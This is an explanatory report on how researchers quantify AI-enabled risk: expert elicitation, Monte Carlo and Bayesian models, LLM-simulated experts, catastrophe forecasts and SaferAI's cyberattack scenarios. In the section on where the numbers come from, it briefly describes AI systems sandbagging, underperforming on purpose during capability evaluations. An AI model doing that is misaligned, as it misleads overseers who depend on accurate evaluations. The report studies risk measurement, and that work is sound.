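To save effort, Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift for cyber probabilities with a baseline above 85%. For one such step this has little effect, since raising 0.85 to 1 can increase the total by at most 18%. But because the probabilities in a chain are multiplied together, leaving out uplift for three such steps could miss an increase of up to 63%.

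### From single values to a distribution

So far each parameter has had one value. In practice, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each set of answers.

They use the Beta distribution for probabilities, which only takes values between 0 and 1. Its two shape parameters, α and β, can be read roughly as counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). Beta(6, 14) and Beta(60, 140) both have a mean of 0.3, but the second is much narrower because it represents about ten times as much evidence.

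Quantities such as the number of gangs have no natural upper limit at 1. For these Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at the mode m. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

An expert who is 80% confident in a range allows a 20% chance that the true value lies outside it. The fitting procedure therefore searches for values of a and b that match the stated confidence, instead of using the expert's lowest and highest values directly.

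The Monte Carlo simulation is then a short loop:

1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every parameter from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers.
3. Put the values through the gates and the equation for H, and store the result.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then read the median and the percentiles off the stored results.

The average of these results can differ a lot from the product of the best guesses. Suppose that in the baseline, the number of gangs follows a PERT distribution from 20 to 120 with a peak at 50, and the number of attempts per gang follows one from 1 to 13 with a peak at 4. Their means are 56.7 and 5. If all the other values stay fixed, the average harm is $34 million, whereas multiplying the best guesses gives $24 million. The average is higher because both ranges extend further above their peaks than below them.

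Drawing all the values from one expert at a time also matters. If one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.2, their chains succeed with probabilities of 0.216 and 0.008, which average 0.112. Averaging their answers for each step first would give 0.4 three times and a product of only 0.064, which matches neither expert's view of the attack.

The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values and leaves out variation from one year to the next. If 5% of the results lie above $100 million, the experts' answers imply a 5% chance that the *average* annual harm is that high, not that one year in twenty will be that bad. In the baseline example, the $2 million per success could mean that every attack costs about that much, or that 99% of attacks cost $1 million and 1% cost $101 million. The loop gives the same output in both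 cases because the average is the same, but in the second case about one year in nine includes a loss of over $100 million.

Murray and colleagues mention that a second loop inside the first could simulate individual years, but they leave it out for simplicity. They accept that their method probably underestimates the total risk where a few events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those extreme events separately.

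### Why modellers assume independence

If two steps are independent and each succeeds half the time, both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose instead that half of all gangs are skilled, and that skilled gangs always pass both steps while unskilled ones always fail both. Each step still succeeds half the time, but the steps are now fully correlated, so both succeed with probability 0.5, twice what the independence assumption gives.

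The error goes the other way for alternative routes, which are joined by an OR gate because only one has to succeed. If two routes are independent and each has a 0.5 probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.75. If they are fully correlated, a gang that fails on one also fails on the other, and the probability is only 0.5. Assuming independence can therefore make a risk look too small or too large, depending on the gate.

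Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by having experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. In the case of the skilled gangs, the right answer for the second step is then 1, and 0.5 × 1 gives the correct 0.5. This works as long as the experts remember to make that assumption.

A risk model that treats its parameters as independent can underestimate risk when they are uncertain for the same reason. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose that each of two steps has a true probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with both values equally likely. If the two probabilities are unrelated, their product averages 0.25. If they are always both low or both high, the product is either 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34, and the chance of the worst case,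 0.64, doubles from 25% to 50%.

Other parameters are linked through money. More gangs would presumably attempt an attack that works more often, so a higher P should raise N, but Murray and colleagues' method does not measure this link. Companies that lose a lot should also spend more on defence, which would lower P again. A model that treats N and P as independent cannot capture either reaction, and nobody can say in advance which would be stronger.

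According to the workshop paper, most current risk models nevertheless assume that their parameters are independent, though the assumption is "rarely justified". The reason is mainly the work needed to estimate dependence. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and each pair could need its own estimate of how closely the two are related. The experts are already overstretched, as one risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. Statisticians can join separate distributions with a function called a copula, but it has its own parameters, and if these are poorly estimated the result may be no better than assuming independence.

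A modeller can account for dependence between steps without estimating the correlation between every pair. For example, Murray and colleagues describe using a common parent, a node such as "attacker skill" with arrows to all the steps it affects. Another option is a quick check in which the modeller calculates the result twice, once with independent steps and once with fully correlated ones. If both results lead to the same decision, there is little reason to estimate the correlations.

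### The missing paths

An OR gate normally includes a leak term, p₀, for routes that nobody has modelled:

P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) … (1 − pₖ)

The leak in an OR gate serves the same purpose as the row for "other" scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's table. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, but say they do not claim to have found every path. They also set the leak to zero for AND gates, where it would represent attacks that succeed without a supposedly necessary step.

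In the ransomware example, gangs got into a network by phishing or through a software flaw. They may also be able to buy stolen passwords or bribe an employee. If so, leaving out these routes underestimates the risk. Adding a leak of 0.1 for them raises the probability of the first step from 0.5 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the baseline harm from $24 million to $26.4 million.

Leaving out routes can make the uplift estimate too high or too low. If AI doesn't help with the missing routes, the probability of the first step with AI rises from 0.6 to 0.64 and the yearly harm to $80.6 million. That is about 3.05 times the new baseline, so the original estimate of 3.15 was slightly too high. If AI makes the missing routes easier and the leak rises to 0.3, the harm reaches $90.7 million, or 3.44 times the new baseline. Modellers are likely to miss novel attacks that AI makes possible, so the second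 case is worth at least a trial calculation.

The nine models also omit whole attack scenarios. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. That holds only if the estimates within each scenario are about right. If an expert overrates AI, or the modeller treats correlated routes as independent, the estimate for a scenario can be too high and offset some of the missing risk.

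### A network for thresholds

The Berkeley white paper by Jackson and colleagues instead proposes a method for determining whether an AI-enabled threat has passed a point that society should not tolerate. Their sample threshold covers AI capabilities that change attackers' methods so much that defence cannot keep up, or that rapidly shift the threat landscape. They would break this threshold down into measurable variables and connect them in a Bayesian network.

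In their illustration, the variables, or nodes, include an AI system's command of language and the quality of email filtering, both of which affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. A full network would end with a node for the threshold itself, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

A small invented case shows how such a node would work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system writes phishing messages at expert level and, independently, a 50% chance that email filters are weak against them. The risk is intolerable with a probability of 0.4 if both are true, 0.1 if only one is, and 0.02 if neither is. The overall probability is then

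0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.117

or about 12%. If an evaluation establishes that the system does write at expert level, this rises to 25%. If better filters then reduce the chance of weak filtering to 20%, it falls to 16%. A regulator could follow this figure as evidence comes in, and see how much a defence has offset a new capability.

The network can also combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary observations. An estimate of 30% with a weight of 20 counts as 6 successes in 20 trials. If field data then add 40 successes in 80 trials, the combined estimate is 46 successes in 100 trials, or 46%.

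The two models differ mainly in what their nodes represent. For Murray and colleagues, a node is usually a step in one attack by one type of actor against fixed defences. For Jackson and colleagues, it is a condition of the wider environment, and defences are variables too. Jackson and colleagues present their network as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which in their view typically needs established historical data. But Murray and colleagues run Monte Carlo simulations on expert estimates, and they use a Bayesian network to connect the steps of an attack.

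In the scenario method, every new scenario needs its own baseline and set of curves, and producing them mostly takes expert time. Most of the work on the threshold network is filling in its probability tables and maintaining it. Someone has to keep supplying evidence and reviewing the arrows as well as the numbers, because a new kind of attack may need a node that does not exist yet. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports, a major source of baseline data, may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell products.

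The scenario method suits people who must decide what to protect, such as a security team, because it shows the step at which most attacks fail and how much money a safeguard would save. The threshold network suits a regulator monitoring how close a whole class of threats is to a limit, provided that people have first agreed on what "intolerable" means. So far, only the scenario method has produced models with a full set of estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers even in those models. Jackson and colleagues have built only small "toy" networks and found no standard method for turning an evaluation result into a probability.

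## Where do the numbers come from?

A modeller can take a parameter from an experiment, from records of past incidents or from expert judgement. Most of the numbers in current AI risk models depend at least partly on judgement, because experiments and records rarely measure the exact quantity in the equation.

### What experiments and records miss

An uplift study, which compares people doing a task with and without AI assistance, can show how much AI helps with one step of an attack, but not how many criminals will adopt the tool, how often they will attack, or how defenders will respond. Capability evaluations can also understate what an AI system can do, because testers may fail to get its best performance or the system may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that either problem would make every risk model that uses those scores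 underestimate risk at the same time. They expect that if modellers added the probability of this to their models, it would matter more than any other parameter.

Incident records describe real attackers and losses, but few document how attackers used AI, and those that do concern older systems. The records also omit attacks that victims keep quiet or never notice. Even a good statistic may not quite match the parameter being estimated. In one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues put the chance that a gang gets its code to run on a smaller company's computers at 50%. They based this partly on a security firm's report that 6% of its alerts concerned suspicious scripts, and partly on an estimate that about half of companies, not necessarily small ones, had advanced detection software. They warn that the "source material is weak" and give a range of 20% to 90%.

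To test its reviewer, the team replaced this estimate with a false one of 85% and cited the same 6% in support, arguing that the small number of alerts showed how hard such scripts are to detect. The 6% therefore does little to settle the estimate, since it fits both 50% and 85%. Of the three false values, the reviewer objected most clearly to the one for collecting the victim's files, which the team had cut from 90% to 25%. However, the published log includes only his comments on the false values, so it doesn't show how many of the nine genuine estimates he would have disputed too.

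The baseline without AI depends heavily on incident records, which become harder to use as attackers adopt AI. For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues mostly used figures from the preceding two or three years, a period in which they think AI gave attackers little help. As late as May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, the benchmark of hacking-competition puzzles.

Newer records mix attacks made with and without AI. Suppose 8% of recorded attacks succeed, and AI raises an attacker's chance of success by half. If a fifth of attackers use AI, the success rate without it is 8% ÷ 1.1, or 7.3%. If four-fifths use it, the rate is 8% ÷ 1.4, or 5.7%. Attackers seldom reveal whether they used AI, so a modeller can't tell from the records alone which baseline is right. The modeller can use records from before attackers had AI, but these also predate any improvement in defences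 since then.

### The IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. In the Delphi method, a common form, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate).

Each expert first works alone, studying the risk model and background data and writing down an estimate and a reason for every parameter. The organisers collate the answers and hold a discussion, mainly about the parameters on which the experts disagree most. Superforecasters take part to probe the experts' reasoning. The experts then make a second set of estimates, without having to agree with each other or change their answers. The organisers combine these estimates.

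For every parameter, the organisers ask each expert, in this order, for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence in the range, from 50% to 100%. The limits come first to reduce overconfidence, because people who begin with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. The stated confidence can in principle be checked, since about 16 of 20 ranges given with 80% confidence should contain the true value. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises of this kind. But an expert who does well on questions with known answers may still do badly on questions about hypothetical AI systems, and nobody has the true values needed to check.

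The procedure is also slow. A risk model with 20 parameters, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, requires 400 numbers from every expert in each round.

### From a benchmark to a parameter

Most of those numbers are points on the curves that link benchmark tasks to parameters. For example, the organisers might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if it had an AI system that could reliably solve a given coding task but nothing harder. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a survey that used similar conditional questions about epidemics.

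Earlier in 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had used the IDEA protocol to link performance on Cybench directly to real-world risk, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The later method uses the same kind of link inside a full risk model, with a separate curve for each parameter that needs one.

The expert has to make a large inference here, because solving a competition puzzle is different from working unnoticed inside a company's network. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to consider what else a system that can solve the puzzle could probably do. Two experts may agree about what the benchmark measures and still give very different answers.

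The benchmarks provide little evidence for some parameters. The team examined two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept only Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Most of the others relied on multiple-choice questions or on AI models to mark the answers. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, so experts have to use an AI system's skill at breaking software to judge how well it would trick an employee.

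Ranking the Cybench tasks by the fastest human team's time is imperfect too, because it makes a tedious task look hard. The experts must also assume that attackers can use all of a system's dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to account separately for safeguards that block some of those uses.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI ran the human procedure on one of its nine cyber scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about AI's effect on quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack) than about its effect on the probabilities of individual steps. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

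This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its chance of success, but the number of attacks could rise tenfold. If one expert expects twice as many attacks and another expects ten times as many, their estimates of total harm will differ by a factor of five even if they agree on everything else. Smaller disagreements about probabilities can still compound when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied.

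To save time, the team also had an AI model play the part of experts. It generated five detailed profiles, including one of a "Red Team Operator" who simulates attacks on large companies. For each profile, the model analysed a benchmark task, then gave a range, criticised its own reasoning and settled on an estimate. The team averaged the five estimates.

Quarks and colleagues tested these simulated experts in a 2025 technical report, *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*. The simulated experts could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks from their descriptions, and they predicted more uplift from systems that could solve harder tasks. They also changed their estimates in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended. Their estimates followed a similar trend to those from one of two human expert groups, for similar reasons.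 This is modest support, because having two groups to compare against made a match more likely.

The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the humans in the nine-expert study. For quantities, they often predicted much less uplift, so their estimates of total risk were lower, and the gap widened for more capable AI systems. Their written reasons suggest this was partly because they were more doubtful than the humans that a system able to solve every Cybench puzzle would be much use in a real attack. They also gave narrower ranges than the humans, even though their instructions told them they had been overconfident in the past.

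The team also checked whether the simulated experts were consistent. Their estimates based on Cybench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points from their estimates for the same AI systems based on BountyBench, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Their accuracy matters because SaferAI used simulated experts to produce estimates across its cyber models, with one human expert checking for implausible values. If the nine human experts were closer to the truth, those models understate what AI adds, but no data yet show which group was right.

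### Is the method circular?

Modellers ask experts how much AI will help attackers, multiply the answers together, and use the product as evidence of the same thing. This can look circular. The checks can look just as circular, because a human reviewer compares the estimates with their own opinion and a simulated expert draws on what people have written.

Murray and colleagues reply that detailed figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. This makes errors easier to spot but adds no evidence about the world.

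Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when two sets of judgements agree, both may still be wrong. To test their estimates against evidence, they hope to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results. One of their models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out enough additional ransomware attacks that security companies should notice. A rise in attacks would still be hard to interpret, because AI capabilities and attack patterns are both changing quickly and the rise could have several causes. Until such tests succeed, the dollar totals only summarise what experts believe, although they are easier to dispute than an opinion given without a model.

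### Forecasting catastrophe directly

Some studies skip the chain of steps and ask for the probability of a catastrophe. Their answers can be very far apart.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, published through MIT's AI risk project. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated whichever of 24 areas of risk they had relevant knowledge of. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 areas. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

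The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives AIRO's first results alongside the LEAP experts' overall forecasts.

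| Panel | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi, highest of 24 areas | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 21.5% by 2030 (mean) |
| LEAP experts | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 (median) |
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 (median) |
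| AIRO | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 (median) |

The MIT figure for 2030 is about 70 times LEAP's. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. This is more than 800 times MIT's threshold for deaths, and financial losses alone can't meet it. The LEAP experts' median for 2050 rose from 2% to 62% when the question changed from this threshold to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

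The question about the smaller event can also be roughly compared with MIT, because both include a $100 billion mark. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031. The context suggests that this figure is conditional on the event happening by 2050, in which case the overall chance by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. If it isn't conditional, the overall chance is 25%. Either figure is close to MIT's 21.5%.

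These estimates are close, but LEAP's should be well above MIT's for a single area of risk, because LEAP's question covers every kind of AI-driven event and sets the threshold at only 50 deaths. If the 18 areas that the MIT panel gave a probability of at least 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes in different areas are probably correlated, and they didn't ask the panel for a combined probability. Even so, the MIT panel seems more pessimistic than LEAP's experts about comparable harms.

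Definitions may explain some of the remaining gap. The MIT scale includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, which need not kill anyone. It also counts damage that builds up gradually, whereas LEAP's question is about an event. Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year.

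The methods also differ, since MIT reports means and LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is 6.9%. The MIT experts divided 100 points among five levels, which may discourage very small answers, because a single point for catastrophe is about three times LEAP's 0.3%. They also assumed no new safeguards, which raised their figures. When they instead assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures, their average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

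Who takes part probably affects the estimates, though this effect is harder to measure. Of the 826 people whom the MIT team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others came through a public form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, especially in their own specialities. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much the choice of participants can matter. In that project, 22 people chosen because they disagreed discussed the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

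Definitions therefore account for most of the 70-fold gap. The rest comes from averaging, answer format, assumed safeguards and choice of experts, but the data aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. A study would have to vary them one at a time to find out. A single median also hides a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

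AIRO and LEAP use almost the same definition of catastrophe, so the definition can't explain why AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's. AIRO's figure is the median of forecasts from four AI models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their forecasts for 2050 run from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median is 6%, so three of the four must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast of 1.5% is below that of the human experts. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share more errors than four unrelated forecasters would.

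The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The institute says that it runs weekly and that each model searches the web before answering, so the forecasts can respond to news faster than a survey. The models may also find published forecasts from panels such as LEAP, and if they do, their agreement with those panels is not independent evidence. The institute's main argument for trusting the forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. But that result comes from questions whose answers are now known, and it is only indirect evidence of how well AI models can forecast a catastrophe by 2050.

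## What do models of AI-enabled cyberattack show?

SaferAI began with cyberattack because it is the easiest AI risk to put into numbers. Attacks happen every day, so a modeller has incidents to start from. Security specialists also share a vocabulary for the stages of an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques, sorts them under 14 "tactics", each an aim such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. Most of the harm is financial, so a modeller can compare a fraud with a blackout in dollars. But Murray and colleagues count only economic harm, which leaves out any deaths from an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

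The catalogue's fourteen broad aims also apply to almost any network, so the modellers did not have to map one company's network in detail and treat it as typical. That would have been a problem because networks differ and data on any particular set-up are scarce.

### Nine attacks

The SaferAI report, which some later papers cite as Barrett et al., covers nine scenarios. The table's last column gives the change in expected yearly harm if attackers had full use of the best AI systems of October 2025.

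| Attacker | Attack | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email against small firms | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Flooding a bank or online service with traffic | Rise |
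| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small company | Rise |
| Crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Fall |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Rise |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a large multi-state power company | Rise |
| A leading state's top-priority unit | Theft of weapons designs from a contractor | Fall |

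All nine begin with a human attacker, so they leave out AI agents that break into a system without anyone asking them to.

Murray and colleagues had to place the AI systems of 2025 in their ranking of benchmark tasks by difficulty. The best agent they knew of on BountyBench had found the flaws in five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This credits it with twelve tasks it had not solved and ignores three hard ones that it had. The public results also lacked newer systems, so Murray and colleagues think their estimate probably understated what AI could do at the time.

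They also estimated the harm at what they call saturation, the point at which AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Across the models, expected harm at saturation is well above the 2025 level. In the scenario with the large power company, for example, the simulated experts thought 2025 systems would give attackers little help with sophisticated break-ins, but expected a system at saturation to give them more.

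The simulated experts explained the two falls by arguing that AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI did most of the tactical work. Murray and colleagues also give a statistical explanation. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess goes up.

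Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline damage from one attack lies between $0.2 million and $10 million, with a peak at $1 million. The PERT formula gives an average of (0.2 + 4 × 1 + 10) ÷ 6, or about $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the peak slightly, to $1.1 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million. The average is now (0.5 + 4 × 1.1 + 2) ÷ 6, or $1.15 million. It has roughly halved, even though the peak rose by a tenth, because the top of the range is much lower. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone, and the same effect may have shrunk some of the seven rises.

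### Ransomware against small and large companies

The scenario with the small company has the most detailed published figures. Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of succeeding in copying and encrypting the victim's data. This gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly harm is about $102 million.

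They checked this against what is known about criminals' incomes. The average successful attack brings in $165,000 in ransom, allowing for the 70% of victims who don't pay. A gang of ten would then take about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. The ten gangs together would take about $20 million. If all such criminals earned as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024, a figure based on different evidence. But the check covers only ransom, which is a fifth of the harm in the model. The rest is the cost of recovery, which is estimated mainly from a survey by one security company.

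With AI, the simulated experts' answers give these results:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, 2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, saturation | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Harm per year, 2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Harm per year, saturation | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

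When Murray and colleagues compare averages with averages, the harm rises with AI. The small gap between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

The ranges are wide. With 2025 AI, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, while going from 2025 AI to saturation only doubles the most likely value. The ratio of the saturation value to the 2025 value may still be more reliable than either dollar figure. If recovery costs twice as much as the experts think, both totals are too low by nearly the same factor and the ratio hardly changes. This supports Murray and colleagues' advice to use the results for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first, and not to base decisions on the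 exact numbers. They call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast.

Even the comparisons depend on whether the estimates come from human experts or simulation. For this scenario, some of the human experts' estimates of the rise in harm were more than ten times the simulated ones. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates.

The large-company scenario has the same gang and method, but the victim is better defended and the gang hopes for a ransom of about $1 million instead of $100,000. Expected harm in this scenario fell with 2025 AI, largely because the simulated experts doubted that AI would help a gang extract more money. The number of gangs attacking large companies rose little and the number of successful attacks rose only modestly, while both rose clearly for small companies.

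### More attacks or better ones?

Murray and colleagues built the pair of ransomware scenarios and the pair on power companies to look for target uplift, the ability to attack bigger or better defended victims. The ransomware pair shows no clear sign of it. The results for power companies are mixed. As AI improves, more attackers target the large company, but successful attacks increase more against the small one.

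The other two kinds of uplift are easier to see. With 2025 AI, attacks are more likely to succeed (efficacy uplift) in every scenario except data theft with bought passwords and the theft of weapons designs. The number of attacks (volume uplift) grows most for the amateur's invoice fraud and for data theft with bought passwords. The data thieves therefore do more harm mainly by attacking more often, which defenders would miss if they assumed that attackers were getting more skilful.

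To divide the credit more exactly, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result among its causes. In a model that only multiplies, the method reduces to comparing logarithms. In the invented ransomware example used earlier to explain the method, harm rose by a factor of 3.15 because the number of gangs rose by 1.2, attempts per gang by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.75. The share due to the better chance of success is

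ln 1.75 ÷ ln 3.15 ≈ 0.49

or 49%. Attempts per gang account for 35% and the number of gangs for 16%. If a factor falls, its share is negative.

No single factor dominates across the nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract more police attention and would need servers and other infrastructure that AI can't supply. The human experts raised similar limits for ransomware. A newcomer usually has to join an established gang's affiliate scheme, and the LockBit gang asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts expected newcomers to set up alone with old, openly available code, while others replied that victims pay gangs whose names they recognise. They also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom, and whether better negotiation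 would matter when gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford. Hacking benchmarks can't settle these questions, which directly affect the total.

In their summary, Murray and colleagues list three tactics where AI most increases an attack's chance of success: getting into the network, getting malicious code to run, and causing the final damage, such as encrypting files. Their detailed results add moving between computers and gaining higher privileges. Neither list holds in every scenario. For example, AI's effect on getting into the network is among the largest in many scenarios but negative in others. A security team would do better to use the scenario closest to its own situation than the general list.

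None of the models lets defenders respond. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true when the defender is a small company, but leaving out defenders' responses makes the results at saturation hard to interpret, because defenders would have access to the same AI systems.

### Counting cost instead of probability

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a different method to find the steps where AI matters. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they collected a "basket" of typical attack chains from over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large set of incidents from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. The 12,000 are attempts to get help from AI and may not all have led to attacks, so they are better evidence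 of what attackers want than of the damage attackers do.

Rodriguez and colleagues then look for bottlenecks, the phases attackers find hardest. Mandiant's investigators reconstruct timelines of attacks, which show where attackers spent their time. Rodriguez and colleagues also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. They compare these costs with AI systems' performance in safety evaluations to find expensive phases that AI could automate or simplify.

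Suppose an attack takes a gang 100 working days, 50 of them spent finding a way in and 5 writing messages to the victim. AI that did all the writing would save the gang 5 days, while AI that halved the time spent finding a way in would save 25 and let the same people make a third more attacks in a year. The chance that each attack succeeds may not change, so in the SaferAI equation this saving would appear as more attempts.

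For an attacker who can keep trying, halving the cost of an attempt lowers the average cost of a success as much as doubling the chance of success does. If an attempt costs $2,000 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $40,000 on average, and either change brings that down to $20,000. Cost is the better measure here because it also shows when an attack becomes profitable. It is also better for modelling preparation. Some of the SaferAI models give the gathering of information and tools a 100% chance of success, since an attack that never gets that far doesn't count as an attempt. That probability can't rise, so if AI saves work at this stage, the modeller has to remember to include the benefit elsewhere in the model.

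If a failed attempt would alert the target, a spy who gets only one chance gains much more from a higher probability of success than from a cheaper attempt. States with large budgets also care less about saving money than amateurs do. Probability of success is therefore the better measure for these attackers, but it is harder to estimate from records because attackers rarely publish their failures. Timelines like Mandiant's are also incomplete, since investigators reconstruct only the attacks that somebody discovered.

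### How much cybercrime is there already?

A percentage increase means little without a starting figure, and published estimates of the world's losses from cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 of them and noted that security companies gain publicity from large numbers. Their own estimate adds three parts:

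- about $200 billion a year that individuals lose directly, scaled up from an American survey of victims;
- about $200 billion in businesses' losses and the cost of dealing with attacks, scaled up from a British government survey;
- about $100 billion in additional spending on defence.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use fraud to make money from stolen data. It excludes lost business, damaged reputations and stolen designs, which are hard to price.

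The FBI's complaints centre, IC3, recorded only $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a lower bound. The two figures differ by a factor of thirty because they count different things. The FBI counts mainly money that left victims' accounts, so it omits spending on defence and most of the cost of recovery. Its complaints also come mostly from Americans. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economy, so its share of the $200 billion lost by individuals would be about $50 billion, which is still three times what individuals and businesses together reported. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to victims who never complain to the FBI but whom a survey can reach.

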